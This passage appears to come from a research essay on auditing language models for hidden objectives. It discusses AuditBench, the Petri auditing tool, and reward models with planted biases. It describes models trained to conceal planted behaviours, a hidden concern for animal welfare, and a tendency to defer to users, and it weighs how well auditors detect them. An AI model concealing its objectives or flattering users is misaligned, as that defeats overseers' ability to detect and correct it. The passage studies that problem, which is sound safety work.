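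A benchmark's choice of behaviour matters just as much, because it can change which method looks better. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but in only 37 when it could also read conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program. For a tendency to defer to users, adding Petri's conversations raised the count from 17 to 41.

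None of these 56 models learned its behaviour from a biased reward, so *AuditBench* tests whether an auditor can find a behaviour but not whether the auditor can trace it to a reward. The two-judge experiment is closer to the problem of finding unforeseen objectives, but its biases are still unusually simple. Each run has one bias, which adds the same large bonus to the reward wherever it appears, and a short phrase describes it completely. Skywork-V2-8B's preference for triple spaces, by contrast, varied with the topic and sometimes reversed. Real reward models also have many preferences, some of which occur together in the same answers. Wang and colleagues leave combinations of biases to future work.

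Researchers must also think of an objective before they can plant it. They can keep it secret from the auditor, but it still comes from ideas that people and language models already have. Recall on planted objectives is therefore weak evidence of how well the auditor would find traits that nobody would think to plant.

Some planted objectives are harder to find than natural ones, so recall on planted objectives is not an upper limit on recall for natural ones. Researchers trained the models in *AuditBench* and Anthropic's test to conceal their behaviour, whereas a reward model that favours long introductions has not been trained to hide that preference. Højmark and colleagues warn that the small amount of training they used to plant objectives probably instils surface patterns rather than deep preferences. A method that works on such patterns may not work on a tendency that developed over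 a long training run.

A more demanding test would plant several objectives of different strengths in one reward, make some of them apply only to rare prompts, and include rewards with no planted objectives to measure false alarms. With few objectives, the estimate of recall would still be rough. If a method found seven out of ten, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 35 to 93 per cent, and the estimate would apply only to objectives similar to those ten.
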